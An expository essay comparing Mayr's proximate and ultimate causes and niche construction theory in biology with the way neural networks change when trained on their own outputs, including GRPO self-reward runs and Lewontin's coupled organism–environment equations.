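# Reciprocal causation and niche construction when neural networks train on their own outputs

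## Mayr's two kinds of cause and the parts of a training run

Reciprocal causation occurs when one thing affects a second and the second later affects the first. Evolutionary biologists use the term for cases in which organisms alter the conditions that later select among them. It can also arise in machine learning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers. Some training uses only material that people have produced. Other training uses the network's own output, such as answers it has written or games it has played against copies of itself, so its current behaviour may help cause its later traits. Biologists have long disputed whether reciprocal causes belong in evolutionary explanations, and both sides start from a distinction that the Harvard zoologist Ernst Mayr made famous in 1961.

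### A warbler in New Hampshire

Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers, all of which he considered legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter. Over the history of its species, it has acquired a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain cues; a screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution and does not migrate. The warbler's physiology responds to day length, and the days had become short enough to make it ready to migrate. Finally, a cold air mass with northerly winds came through on the 25th, prompting it to leave.

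Mayr sorted these causes into two pairs, both of which are needed to fully explain migration. Day length and the cold front, which act on the bird's physiology, are proximate causes, the immediate factors that explain how a trait works. The lack of winter food and the inherited disposition are ultimate causes, the historical factors that explain why the trait exists. Natural selection is usually the main historical factor.

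Mayr also thought the distinction would settle many disputes. He took an example from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb objected that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpoles, which cannot live on land, makes their legs grow. Mayr saw no conflict between the two explanations, because the earlier writers had given an ultimate cause and Loeb a proximate one.

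The distinction also helped mark out a domain for evolutionary biology at a time when molecular biology was booming, as Brown (2020) recounts in *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*. Many biologists came to assume that they could answer "why" questions without knowing how bodies develop. For example, the standard ultimate explanation of the horse's single-toed hoof is that ancestors with smaller side toes survived and reproduced at higher rates. This explanation leaves out how toes grow. That omission is safe if variation is isotropic, meaning that it has no preferred direction, so that selection alone sets the direction of change. Brown calls this assumption an empirical bet, because biologists expect it to hold in most cases but know that it fails in some.

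### Two meanings of "ultimate"

Mayr noticed that "why" is ambiguous. It can mean "how come?", which asks for a history, or "what for?", which asks for a purpose or function, and he said that evolutionary biologists have the historical question in mind. Many of his readers took "ultimate" the other way. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, found that the pair of terms had come to run together two separate contrasts: immediate against historical causes, and mechanism against adaptive function. Mayr had stressed the first, and many evolutionary biologists were using his words for the second. Haig's advice was to drop "ultimate cause" altogether, as ambiguous. (The philosophers Scholl and Pigliucci doubt that Mayr's text supports a reading in terms of past and present causes.)

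The two meanings differ when a trait spreads by chance (random drift), because such a trait has a history but no adaptive function. Brown lists drift among the possible ultimate causes. *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design* (2013) treats the inclusion of drift as a reason to reject the historical reading, and criticises the biologist Kevin Laland and his co-authors for adopting that reading. In *More on how and why* (2012), Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues had given natural selection as their example of an ultimate cause and agreed that Mayr's distinction still has explanatory value.

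In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen expanded Mayr's two kinds of cause into four questions. Nesse (2019), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, classes mechanism and individual development as proximate, and evolutionary history and adaptive significance as evolutionary, which Mayr had called "ultimate". For fever, the mechanism is whatever detects the relevant cues and adjusts body temperature, and the adaptive significance is the advantage that fever gives. Nesse also reports that Mayr came to prefer "evolutionary explanations" because of the associations of "ultimate", though the older word is still used. Its historical sense is the useful one for asking where a trait came from, because it leaves open whether the trait has any benefit.

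Mayr's warbler responds to a winter that would come whether or not warblers migrated, but other organisms help create the conditions they face. People changed their diet by planting crops and processing food, and the new diet favoured gene variants that help digest starch. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) gives this as an example of niche construction, the process by which organisms change their own or others' selective environment, meaning the conditions that determine which variants do better.

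### What happens in a training run

Both of Mayr's questions make sense for a neural network. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe two research programmes. Mechanistic interpretability mostly studies finished networks and looks for the circuits that produce a given behaviour, while developmental interpretability studies the training process. They suggest that Tinbergen's four questions may also be useful to AI researchers. By extension, a circuit is a proximate cause of what a network does, and the ultimate causes lie in its training.

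The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. For any prompt, they determine the probability of every possible answer, and these probabilities are the policy. A language model writes by drawing one word fragment at a time from its policy, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In a game, the policy gives the probability of each move.

Training changes a network's parameters through gradient updates. A gradient is a list of how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower some measure of performance, and the update moves all the parameters a small step in the direction of improvement. In the first stage of a language model's training, the data are existing text, and each update makes the target, the fragment that comes next, more probable. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an action or answer, a rule called the reward function scores it, and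 the update makes high-scoring ones more probable.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small training run. The network was Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about two billion parameters. Training took 600 steps and used 2,400 prompts, each of them once. At every step the network received four prompts and wrote 16 answers to each, and each of the 64 answers got a score from 0 to 9. Unusually, the network gave the scores itself. The training method, GRPO, makes answers more probable if they score above the average for their group of 16, and less probable if they score below it. The network that answers the next four prompts therefore differs slightly from the one that answered the last four.

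Data that the current network produces are on-policy. Data from anywhere else are off-policy, including textbooks, another model's answers, and the network's own answers from a hundred steps ago. The distinction can blur in practice, because a large system may generate answers in bulk and still be learning from the last of them several updates later. Off-policy data may therefore still depend heavily on the network, though on an earlier version of it.

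### The same reward function, a different training signal

The training signal consists of the data, scores and targets that together determine an update. The reward function is only one part of it, so the signal can change a great deal while the reward function stays the same.

Suppose the rule gives 1 for a correct solution to an arithmetic problem and 0 for a wrong one, and the network makes 16 attempts. If every attempt fails, every score equals the group's average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. If one attempt succeeds, it scores 15/16 above the average and the others score 1/16 below, so the update strongly reinforces whatever the successful attempt happened to do. If eight succeed, each scores only 1/2 above the average. (GRPO commonly also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes these sizes but leaves the all-failure case at zero.) The rule and the problem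 are the same in each case, but the network is different, and so are the attempts it produces.

A network's initial behaviour can matter even where it does not affect the reward. The LessWrong post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* considers two ways of completing a task that earn the same reward but differ in some other respect. In its simulations, the behaviour a network shows at the start can grow stronger during training.

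Suppose a policy has one adjustable number per option, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those numbers. Habit A has probability 0.6 and earns 1, habit B has probability 0.2 and also earns 1, and failure has probability 0.2 and earns 0. The average reward is 0.8. The expected gradient for each option is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, or 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B. One update of size 1 therefore takes A from 3 times as probable as B to about 3.25 times. Both habits earn the same reward, but A is reinforced more because the network produces it more often. If A ends up dominant, this process answers "how come?", but "what for?" has no answer because A earned no more reward than B.

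A network can affect its own updates without changing the signal. When it trains on a fixed body of text, the size of each update depends on how badly its current parameters predict the next fragment, but the text and the targets stay the same whatever the network does.

### Counterparts and where they fail

Researchers have long compared evolution with learning, and part of the comparison is mathematically exact. The replicator equation describes how the mix of strategies in a population changes. A strategy's share x grows at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is its payoff and f̄ is the population's average payoff. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents this equation as the limit of certain policy updates as the steps become very small. One such update is Cross learning, which raises an action's probability in proportion to the reward it has just earned. The result covers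 only particular rules, and the gradient rule in the calculation above behaves differently because it widened the ratio between two equally rewarded habits, which the replicator equation would keep constant.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, reaches further. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two terms:

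Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

The first is the covariance between relative fitness w and the trait θ, so it captures the spread of fitter types. The second captures changes in the trait values themselves. As a population bunches up around its average, the statistical slopes in these terms turn into gradients, and what remains is a formula for a single set of parameters:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is the force towards better performance, M rescales it, b represents biases such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. Natural selection and the common training algorithms fit the formula with different choices of terms. Frank says the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so the fit is not evidence that a network in training undergoes evolution in the biologist's sense.

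Other recent work uses the vocabulary of selection for practical purposes. The post *value dynamics* (2026) tracks how a model's values shift in training with the breeder's selection differential, which is the average among selected candidates minus the average among all candidates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) matches fitness with expected reward, selection with exploitation (using actions that have worked well), and mutation with exploration (trying other actions). The table below draws on these pairings; its last row is an inference from the definition of a selective environment.

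| In evolution | Nearest counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Organism | The network with its current parameters (in the replicator mathematics, a single action or answer) |
| Variation | Differences among the answers that the policy produces |
| Selection | Scoring, then an update that makes better-scoring answers more probable |
| Selective environment | Whatever determines which answers do better: the prompts, the reward function, any opponents, the other answers in the group |

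The first row is the weakest. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) also treats selection as a kind of learning, but the learner is a population, which comes to hold more of the genotypes that suit its environment. An ordinary training run changes the parameters of a single network, and neither the network nor its answers reproduce. When one warbler starves, the genes of the surviving warblers don't change, but all of a network's behaviours depend on the same parameters, so an update that rewards an arithmetic answer can also change how the network writes letters. For a related reason, *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, separates the part of an update that reweights variants the policy already supports from the part that moves the policy towards new ones. Only the reweighting looks much like selection.

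A training run plays the role Mayr gave to ultimate causes, because it is the history that explains why a network has one trait and not another. That is enough to make the comparison worth pursuing, though one could object that the whole run is a proximate cause. The objection is fair as far as the biology goes, since a single network changing over time resembles an animal growing up and learning, and Nesse's grid puts individual development on the proximate side.

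Variation also differs between organisms and networks. Mayr stressed that mutations occur without regard to what the organism needs. A policy's answers cluster where earlier updates have concentrated probability, so the assumption that variation is isotropic (equally likely in every direction) looks poor for a network from the start.

Training differs from natural selection, which Mayr insisted has no purpose, because it has designers. Nobody chose the New Hampshire winter to make birds migrate, but people choose reward functions, usually to produce some behaviour, so "what for?" has a literal answer for the traits they were aiming at. If they dislike what the network is doing, they can also rewrite the reward function partway through a run, in which case the network's behaviour has helped to change even the reward function.

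## The argument that organisms shape their own selection

Fifty years after Mayr's paper appeared in *Science*, Laland and four colleagues revisited it in the same journal. They agreed that a warbler's migration has both proximate and ultimate causes, but objected that migration is an unusually convenient example. Its causes divide neatly into the two kinds because of particular facts about migration that aren't true of many other traits.

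### Migration, tails and soil

Migration takes energy and exposes birds to danger, so selection must have favoured it for some reason. Birds descend from flightless dinosaurs, so their earliest ancestors probably didn't migrate, and migration is the new trait to explain. Physiologists can find out how day length prepares a bird for departure without knowing why selection favoured that response, and evolutionary biologists can ignore the physiology. They can work separately mainly because the seasons depend on the tilt of the Earth's axis, not on birds.

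A peacock's tail is different because the source of selection on it, peahens' preference for some males over others, is itself a trait that evolves. The preference helps explain the tails, and it exists because tails varied and that variation correlated with fitness. A peahen's choice on a particular day looks like a textbook proximate event, since it results from her inherited tendencies and her experience while growing up. It also helps determine which tails the next generation inherits. An ultimate explanation of the tail therefore has to include how peahens choose, which depends partly on how they develop.

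It may also be impossible to say whether the cycle started with a preference or with differences in fitness among males. If it started with a preference that peahens acquired during their lives, a developmental process set off the evolutionary change.

Few biologists would object to this example. Laland and colleagues acknowledge that biologists already used reciprocal causes to explain sexual selection and coevolution, in which two species, such as a predator and its prey, evolve in response to each other. Laland and colleagues wanted to apply them much more widely, and one of their examples was the earthworm. Soil conditions select for certain traits in earthworms, including the organs that control their water balance. But earlier earthworms produced much of that soil by burrowing, dragging in leaves and mixing plant matter with minerals.

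*Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction* (Laland and Sterelny, 2006) describes how earthworms have kept the kidneys of their freshwater ancestors and produce as much urine as a freshwater animal, which should make it hard to survive on land. They survive because their tunnels, mucus and calcite change the soil's structure so that they can draw water from it more easily, and the soil in effect serves as an extra pair of kidneys. An animal can come to match its surroundings because either one changes, and in this case much of the change was in the soil.

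Most biologists assume this began when new genes allowed the worms' ancestors to live in soil and alter it a little. Laland and Sterelny think flexible behaviour may have come first, and selection for better burrowing later. They offer no evidence to decide between the two histories, but in both, the worms' activity later affects selection on worms.

The contrast with migration is also less sharp than it looks. In an endnote, Laland and colleagues concede that migration does not require flight, so the first birds may already have migrated, and that some birds learn to migrate partly from other birds. They suspect that reciprocal causation occurs in migration too.

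### The two causal diagrams

The review presents the disagreement in two diagrams whose arrows show causal influences. In the first, which represents Mayr's view, genes and environment together produce an organism's traits, and the traits and environment together determine its fitness. Each generation's genes come from the genes and fitness of the previous generation. No arrow leads from the organism to the environment, so a parent's traits can affect its descendants' traits only through fitness, meaning how many offspring the parent leaves. A biologist who uses this diagram can treat development as a black box, because development adds no other route from one generation to the next.

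The second diagram adds arrows from an organism's traits to its environment and to the activity of its genes. While the organism is growing, these effects alter its development and the adult it becomes. They can also change the next generation's environment, which affects how the young develop and which variants do well. In this diagram, a worm's burrowing can influence its descendants through the soil as well as through the number of offspring it leaves.

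The arrows in the second diagram always run forward in time, from burrowing in one generation to soil and worms in a later one. Nothing in the diagram causes itself, though the word "reciprocal" can suggest a circle. Laland and Sterelny had preferred "reciprocal causation" to "cyclical causation" because an evolving system does not return to its starting point.

Laland and Sterelny were answering Richard Dawkins, who had written that cyclical causation left him cold. He argued that an experimenter who changes a body does not change its genes, whereas a change in the genes sometimes changes the body, so causation runs only from genes to bodies. Laland and Sterelny accept this for bodies but not for environments. If organisms alter their surroundings in the same way for many generations, and the altered surroundings favour one version of a gene over another, then the organisms' activity precedes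 the genetic change and helps to cause it. This answers Dawkins if the genetic change is a change in how common a gene is in the population, but his point still holds for the genes of any single animal.

The difference between the diagrams is also testable in principle. Each set of arrows implies that some quantities will be statistically independent once others are held fixed, so observations can count against a diagram even where nobody can run an experiment. For example, if we already know the past state of the soil, also knowing how much worms burrowed in the past should help predict today's soil on the second diagram but not on Mayr's.

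### What the review keeps of Mayr and what it rejects

Laland and colleagues accept Mayr's claim that proximate and ultimate explanations answer different questions and should not compete, and they call it a useful guide across biology. They reject his second claim, that ultimate explanations deal only with biological evolution and cannot invoke proximate processes such as development. They say many biologists hold the second claim because they wrongly think it follows from the first.

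Two questions can be distinct even when the same fact helps answer both. For example, how a peahen chooses a mate helps explain both how peafowl breed and why peacocks have long tails.

The review traces several seemingly unrelated disputes to this disagreement. Some researchers who study human cooperation treat teaching, imitation and punishment as proximate causes because they are mechanisms that produce cooperative behaviour. Others hold that these practices change which inclinations are advantageous, and so help explain why people evolved to cooperate. Linguists similarly disagree over whether the learning of languages from one generation to the next can explain their structure.

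Another dispute concerns the variants that development makes likely. The way the stickleback pelvis develops may have helped separate populations adapt quickly, and in similar ways, to lakes left by the last ice age. This is evidence against isotropic variation. A bias in development affects which variants arise, and can do so even in an animal that leaves its surroundings unchanged, whereas the earthworm alters the conditions that select it. The review counts both as ways for proximate processes to enter ultimate explanations.

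Laland and colleagues end their review by proposing that biologists treat reciprocal causation as the general case and one-way selection, from environment to organism, as the special case in which feedback is small enough to ignore. They suggest that reciprocal causation may be very general in living systems, "perhaps even universal". Biologists have usually assumed that selection runs one way and treated feedback as an exception that needs a special explanation.

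The proposal loses no generality, since any one-way relation can be treated as a two-way relation with one direction set to zero. In practice, it shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who wants to leave the feedback out. The support for this shift is a long list of examples, which does not show how often the feedback is large. Several biologists and philosophers defended Mayr in an exchange of papers in 2013.

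### Lewontin's equations

The idea of feedback small enough to ignore has an exact form, which comes from the Harvard geneticist Richard Lewontin. He gave it in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin, 1983), an essay that he first published alone and that later became a chapter of a book with the ecologist Richard Levins. Lewontin thought that Darwinism had turned the organism into a passive object. Internal forces supply random variants, external forces choose among them, and the organism is merely where the two meet. He wrote the standard view as a pair of equations:

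dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

Here O is the state of the organism, E is the state of the environment, and d/dt means the rate at which each of them changes. The organism's evolution depends on its environment and also on what it is already like, because different species respond differently to the same conditions. The environment changes according to laws of its own. Lewontin's alternative alters only the second equation:

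dE/dt = g(O, E)

The environment's rate of change now also depends on the organism, so neither equation can be solved without the other. Biologists already described predators and prey this way, since each is part of the other's environment. Lewontin said that a correct theory needs at least this pair of coupled equations.

He left f and g unspecified, but a simple choice shows what the extra O does. Suppose that

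dO/dt = E − O

dE/dt = s + kO − E

The trait O moves towards whatever value the environment favours. The environment responds to a constant outside influence s and, with strength k, to the organism. If k is below 1, both settle at s/(1 − k). In the one-way case, where k = 0, they settle at s, so outside influences alone determine the result. With k = 0.01 they settle at about 1.01s, and a biologist who left out the feedback would be wrong by about one per cent. With k = 0.5 they settle at 2s, and half of the environment's final state comes from the organism. At k = 1 or above, each drives the other upwards without limit. A negative k describes an organism that offsets changes in its environment. With k = −1 they settle at s/2, so an outside disturbance has half the effect it would have without feedback.

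On this view, whether causation counts as reciprocal depends on the size of k. A network that trains on a fixed body of text has k = 0.

Lewontin illustrated this with the sea lion, which descends from a carnivore that lived on land. At first, water was marginal to the animal's life. A slight improvement in swimming led it to spend a larger share of its energy in water. This strengthened selection for limbs suited to swimming, which made its life still more aquatic. The animal came to spend more of its life in the sea while the sea itself stayed the same, so E has to mean the environment as the animal experiences it.

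That reading leads Lewontin to a larger claim, that organisms construct every aspect of their environment. He argues that stones are part of the environment of a thrush that breaks snail shells on them, but not of a woodpecker in the tree above. This is a fair point about what is relevant to a species, but if it counts as construction, every trait constructs an environment and no case of one-way causation is left for comparison. The coupled equations require only that a change in the organism affects the conditions under which it is later selected, as when white pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them.

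### Relocation, perturbation and buffering

John Odling-Smee, an Oxford biologist, named the process niche construction in 1988. In *Niche Construction*, which made the fullest case for it, Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003) hold that organisms have two roles in evolution: they carry genes, and they modify some of the selection pressures on their own genes and those of other species. Any organism that feeds, builds, excretes or chooses where to live modifies these pressures to some extent.

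An organism can change the selection pressures it faces without altering its surroundings. Laland and Sterelny define niche construction by a change in the relation between organism and environment, so moving to a new habitat counts. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) calls such moves "relocation" and physical changes to the surroundings "perturbation".

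By this definition Mayr's warbler is a niche constructor. It cannot alter the New Hampshire winter, but it avoids selection by that winter when it migrates. Whether causation in migration runs only one way therefore depends on whether "environment" means the seasons, which the bird does not affect, or the conditions it lives through, which it does. Anyone claiming that a process is or isn't reciprocal has to specify which meaning they are using.

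Kinds of niche construction also differ in their effect on selection. Counteractive niche construction offsets a change that would otherwise reach the organism, like the negative k in the equations above. Termite mounds, for example, hold temperature and humidity steady and keep out nearly all predators. Inceptive niche construction introduces a new condition and so creates new selection. Either kind can work by relocation or by perturbation.

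| | Relocation | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Counteractive | A lizard moves into the shade as the day heats up | Termites build a mound with a steady temperature |
| Inceptive | People settle in a climate that is new to them | People begin to farm cattle for milk |

Dairy farming is the best-studied of these examples. Most adults cannot digest much lactose, the sugar in milk. Gene variants that let adults digest it are common in populations with a long history of dairying. Laland and Sterelny report a model in which such a variant becomes common within about 300 generations, or 6,000 years, only if the children of milk drinkers reliably become milk drinkers too. In a separate comparison of populations, researchers concluded that dairying spread before the gene variants did. The peoples who practise dairy farming have no gene for it that others lack, so the practice cannot be merely an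 effect of earlier selection on genes. Dairying is therefore stronger evidence for the theory than a beaver's dam, which is at least partly a product of genes for building dams.

Even for the beaver, niche construction theory adds to Dawkins's older idea of the extended phenotype, an adaptation that genes produce outside the body. Dawkins's idea covers the dam's effect on the genes for building it. The lake behind the dam also alters selection on other beaver traits, such as social behaviour and vulnerability to disease, and Laland, Matthews and Feldman want biologists to study those effects as well. They also count by-products as niche construction. Snails in the Negev desert, for example, eat lichens that grow inside limestone, swallowing some of the rock and excreting it. Odling-Smee and colleagues estimate that this produces 0.7 to 1.1 tonnes of weathered rock per hectare each year. The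 weathered rock is a major source of soil there, though making soil is not an adaptation of the snails.

A definition this wide has an obvious cost. Every organism has a metabolism, and every metabolism changes its surroundings, so niche construction is universal and a mere instance of it is of no interest. Laland and Sterelny admit as much and reply that what matters is whether it affects evolution. Laland, Matthews and Feldman turn that reply into a test with three criteria:

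1. The organism significantly modifies environmental conditions.
2. The modification influences selection on some organism, either the constructor or another.
3. At least one population evolves in response.

Something is niche construction if it meets the first two criteria, and meeting the third shows that it has caused evolution. Biologists have not yet shown that many familiar examples, including most animals' nests and burrows, meet the third. The better evidence comes from a few well-studied cases, such as experiments with microbes in which niche construction evolved rapidly under a broad range of conditions.

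### What later generations inherit

A change that organisms make to their environment has to last to affect their evolution. Rain may wash away a population's waste, or another species may eat it, before it can affect selection. Odling-Smee and colleagues describe two ways for a change to persist. One is repetition. Weather and passing animals often destroy a spider's web within a day, but the spider builds another, so spiders have almost always had webs around them for countless generations. Some spiders of the genus *Cyclosa* now add dummy spiders to their webs, probably to draw attacks by birds.

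The other way is ecological inheritance, in which the modification itself outlasts its maker. Families of beavers often maintain a dam for decades, and a termite mound can survive many generations of termites. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, a setting that has apparently selected for chicks that hatch early and push the host's eggs out. An earlier article, also called *Niche Construction* (1996), distinguishes these cases from the spider's. Young spiders inherit genes for building webs but not the webs themselves, whereas a cuckoo chick receives both its genes and its surroundings from its mother.

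Ecological inheritance can create a lag between selection on one gene and the evolution of another. The 1996 article illustrates this with two earthworm genes. One affects how much the worms process the soil, and the other affects a trait whose value depends on the soil, such as how much mucus the worm secretes. As the first gene spreads, altered soil builds up over many generations before selection on the second gene begins to shift. If selection on the first gene later stops or reverses, the soil goes on accumulating for a while, and the second gene continues to change in its original direction. Laland and Sterelny call this evolutionary momentum. They also describe an opposite effect, inertia, in which a population at equilibrium needs unusually prolonged or strong selection to move it. These results come from mathematical models of two genes, so they show that such effects are possible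 but not how common they are.

### Do organism-made environments select differently?

Both sides of this dispute agree that organisms change their surroundings, but they disagree about whether doing so is itself an evolutionary process. The philosophers Aaby and Ramsey describe a "revisionary" reading, in which niche construction is an evolutionary process that runs alongside natural selection and directs or counteracts it. The biologist Douglas Futuyma rejected this reading. Laland reports in *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different* that Futuyma accepted that niche construction can influence or even cause natural selection, but thought it no more an evolutionary process than a changing environment is. If Futuyma is right, selection caused by something organisms build, such as a nest, should look much the same as selection caused by the weather.

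Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, using selection gradients that other biologists had measured in wild populations. A selection gradient describes how steeply fitness rises or falls with a trait, after accounting for selection on related traits. The researchers predicted that organisms that regulate their surroundings would face weaker selection, and that it would vary less from year to year and from place to place.

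The team collected 1,045 gradients measured in more than one year and 257 measured in more than one place. Andrew Clark and Dominik Deffner, who had not published on the subject before, classified the source of selection in each case without seeing the gradient. They classed a source as constructed if organisms had made or chosen it and kept it within bounds, as with a nest or a burrow, and classed other sources as non-constructed or mixed. They worked separately and agreed closely, with scores of 0.91 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Laland and Odling-Smee were among the authors, but so was John Endler, an expert on measuring selection who was sceptical of the theory.

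Selection varied much less between years when organisms had influenced its source. The 99% credible intervals (the ranges that contain the true value with 99% probability under the model) for the two groups did not overlap. The result held when the team counted only physical structures such as nests, and when it counted only choices of habitat or food. It also held whether the species under selection or another species had done the constructing. The team then deliberately misclassified a random tenth of the data in each of 1,000 runs, and the 95% intervals still did not overlap in 98.3% of them.

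The other two predictions had less support. Selection from constructed sources was weaker, as expected, but the distributions partly overlapped when the team pooled constructed with mixed cases. The difference between places was slight, and it reversed when the analysis included only studies that had measured both kinds of source. The small sample may explain this, since the difference between years also vanished in 28% of trials when the team cut the between-year data set to the size of the between-place one.

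Only 48 of the 1,045 gradients measured across years were purely constructed, and they came from three studies of three species. The main comparison therefore relies on 463 mixed gradients, in which organisms and outside forces both played a part. The coders mostly went by what the original researchers believed was driving selection when they assigned sources. Clark and colleagues call their analysis provisional.

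The definition of "constructed" also limits the result, because it required organisms to regulate the source of selection. Where several species acted on a source in inconsistent ways, the coders classed it as non-constructed, even though organisms were responsible for it. The study therefore compares regulated environments with unregulated ones. That comparison is still informative, because a steady nest does not guarantee steady selection on the chicks inside it, but it provides little evidence about organisms that disrupt their surroundings. The theory predicts that inceptive niche construction can make selection stronger, but the team found only eight relevant gradients, too few to test this.

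Gradients also cover only part of the loop, because they measure selection at a given time and do not show that a population later evolved because of what its members, or another species, had built. Laland accepts that the study does not prove that niche construction biases evolution, but says that finding no difference would have undermined the idea. The study does count against Futuyma's comparison, at least for changes between years and for organisms that keep their surroundings steady.

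The theory's main advocates have since restated and widened it. In *Niche Construction: How Life Contributes to Its Own Evolution* (2024), Odling-Smee argues that the activity of organisms is part of the evolutionary process, alongside natural selection. Laland, who now publishes as Kevin Lala, wrote *Evolution Evolving* (2024) with Tobias Uller, Nathalie Feiner, Marcus Feldman and Scott Gilbert. They place niche construction among several ways in which development affects evolution, along with biased variation and non-genetic inheritance. They also argue that species differ in how readily they evolve because these developmental processes have themselves evolved.

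## Defences of Mayr's distinction and the replies to them

In 2013, Laland and his co-authors expanded their case against Mayr in the journal *Biology & Philosophy*, and five sets of commentators replied. Ward Watt and Brett Calcott found further faults in Mayr's scheme, while Haig wanted only to drop the word "ultimate". Thomas Dickins and Robert Barton, writing together, and Andy Gardner defended the scheme. None of the three denied that organisms change their surroundings, but they disputed whether this gives biologists a reason to think differently about causes, as most defenders have before and since.

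### Do the critics need the distinction they attack?

Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, argue that Laland and colleagues rely on the distinction they want to replace, and that standard theory already accounts for the feedback they describe.

The first charge is that anyone who says proximate and ultimate causes interact has already accepted that there are two kinds, because only distinct things can interact. Laland and his co-authors replied that they had never wanted to merge the question of how a trait works with the question of how it came about, and that biologists can keep the two questions apart without using Mayr's terms.

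Dickins and Barton have a point about wording, since the 2011 review described proximate and ultimate factors as interacting. But their objection doesn't apply to the earthworm example. Worms and soil are distinct things, and a biologist can describe how each changes the other without classing either as proximate or ultimate.

Rama (2024), in *Explanatory Domains and Reciprocal Causation*, accepts the logical point but draws a different conclusion from it. He describes a blackbird that has nested in his lemon tree, and thinks the bird is interacting with just a tree, not with ultimate causes. In his view, every cause of evolution acts on individuals, and natural selection is a statistical summary of what happens to them. A trait's fitness is an average over the individuals that have it. Asking how much of a trait is due to development and how much to selection is then like asking how much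 of a class's average mark is due to the pupils and how much to the average.

Many philosophers think that selection is a real cause, and Rama's argument won't persuade them. Whether or not they are right, his advice to describe loops by naming the things that act on each other, such as a bird and a tree, rather than "development" and "evolution", is sound.

Dickins and Barton also say that Mayr never denied that development can affect evolution. Laland and his co-authors replied that historians agree he did, and cited the philosopher and historian Ron Amundson, who concluded that Mayr thought the irrelevance of development followed from the distinction itself. Massimo Pigliucci recounts in The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology* that Mayr did not use the distinction against biologists who wanted development in evolutionary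 theory until the 1980s. But in 1963 Mayr had also written that animals may first change their behaviour, for example by moving to a new habitat, and acquire the bodily adaptations afterwards. Laland and Sterelny suspect that something close to this happened with earthworms.

### Is the explanation new?

The second charge, that standard theory already covers these cases, led to an argument about sticklebacks. Populations in separate lakes have repeatedly lost the pelvis. Laland and his co-authors attributed this partly to a control gene that mutates unusually often, and a single mutation in it can remove the pelvis. Dickins and Barton answered that lineages differ in their proximate machinery and that selection acts on the results as usual. They thought it a misunderstanding to treat natural selection and developmental bias as different explanations.

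Dickins and Barton also asked for predictions that biologists did not already make. Laland and his co-authors responded with a list of contrasts, some of which appear below.

| | Standard account | Account with developmental bias or plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of a new variant | A genetic mutation | A mutation, or a response of the growing body to its surroundings, with genetic change following |
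| Who has it first | One individual | Possibly many individuals at once |
| Its direction | Random, and usually harmful | Often directional and functional |
| Similar but isolated populations | Different mutations, typically of small effect | Often the same mutation again |

Their best example of the right-hand column is the house finch, which spread rapidly across North America. Parents and chicks responded to the new conditions with coordinated changes in several traits, which exposed genetic differences to strong selection. The stickleback case is less secure. The ancestral population may already have carried the useful variants at low frequency, which would explain the repetition without a high mutation rate. Laland and his co-authors granted that this explanation may be tenable and asked only that biologists test both.

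The predictions differ, so the charge of misunderstanding fails. But almost all of them concern where variation comes from, not how organisms change their environments. A stickleback's loss of its pelvis, for example, does not alter its lake. These predictions are therefore not evidence that standard theory has trouble with feedback.

### When a loop is only a series of one-way steps

Dickins and Barton summed up niche construction as the idea that what comes before influences what comes next. In reply, Laland and his co-authors conceded that reciprocal causation would reduce to "repeated bouts of unidirectional causation" if it turned out that development introduces no novelty and gives selection no direction.

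Suppose that genes fully specify how an animal builds. An environment favours certain genes, those genes produce a certain structure, the structure changes the environment, and the changed environment favours other genes. Each step in this loop runs one way, and a biologist who knew the original environment and the available mutations could work out the rest. Mayr's scheme, applied repeatedly, would cover the whole loop. It would fall short only if the organism contributed something that earlier selection did not put there, such as a learned habit or a new response to unfamiliar conditions.

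A small addition to the equations for organism and environment in the previous section separates the two ideas. The trait O moved towards whatever value the environment favoured, and the environment E responded to an outside influence s and, with strength k, to the organism. Now let development push the trait away from the favoured value by an amount d:

dO/dt = E − O + d

dE/dt = s + kO − E

When k is below 1, the trait settles at (s + d)/(1 − k) and the environment at (s + kd)/(1 − k). Four settings illustrate the effect of each term, with s and d in the same arbitrary units.

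| s | k | d | Trait settles at | Environment settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, strong feedback only amplifies the outside influence, so both results would be zero if s were zero. This is the case the concession describes. The second row is like the stickleback, with a bias in development and no effect on the environment. In the last row, the environment shifts without any outside influence, because development changed the trait and the trait changed the environment.

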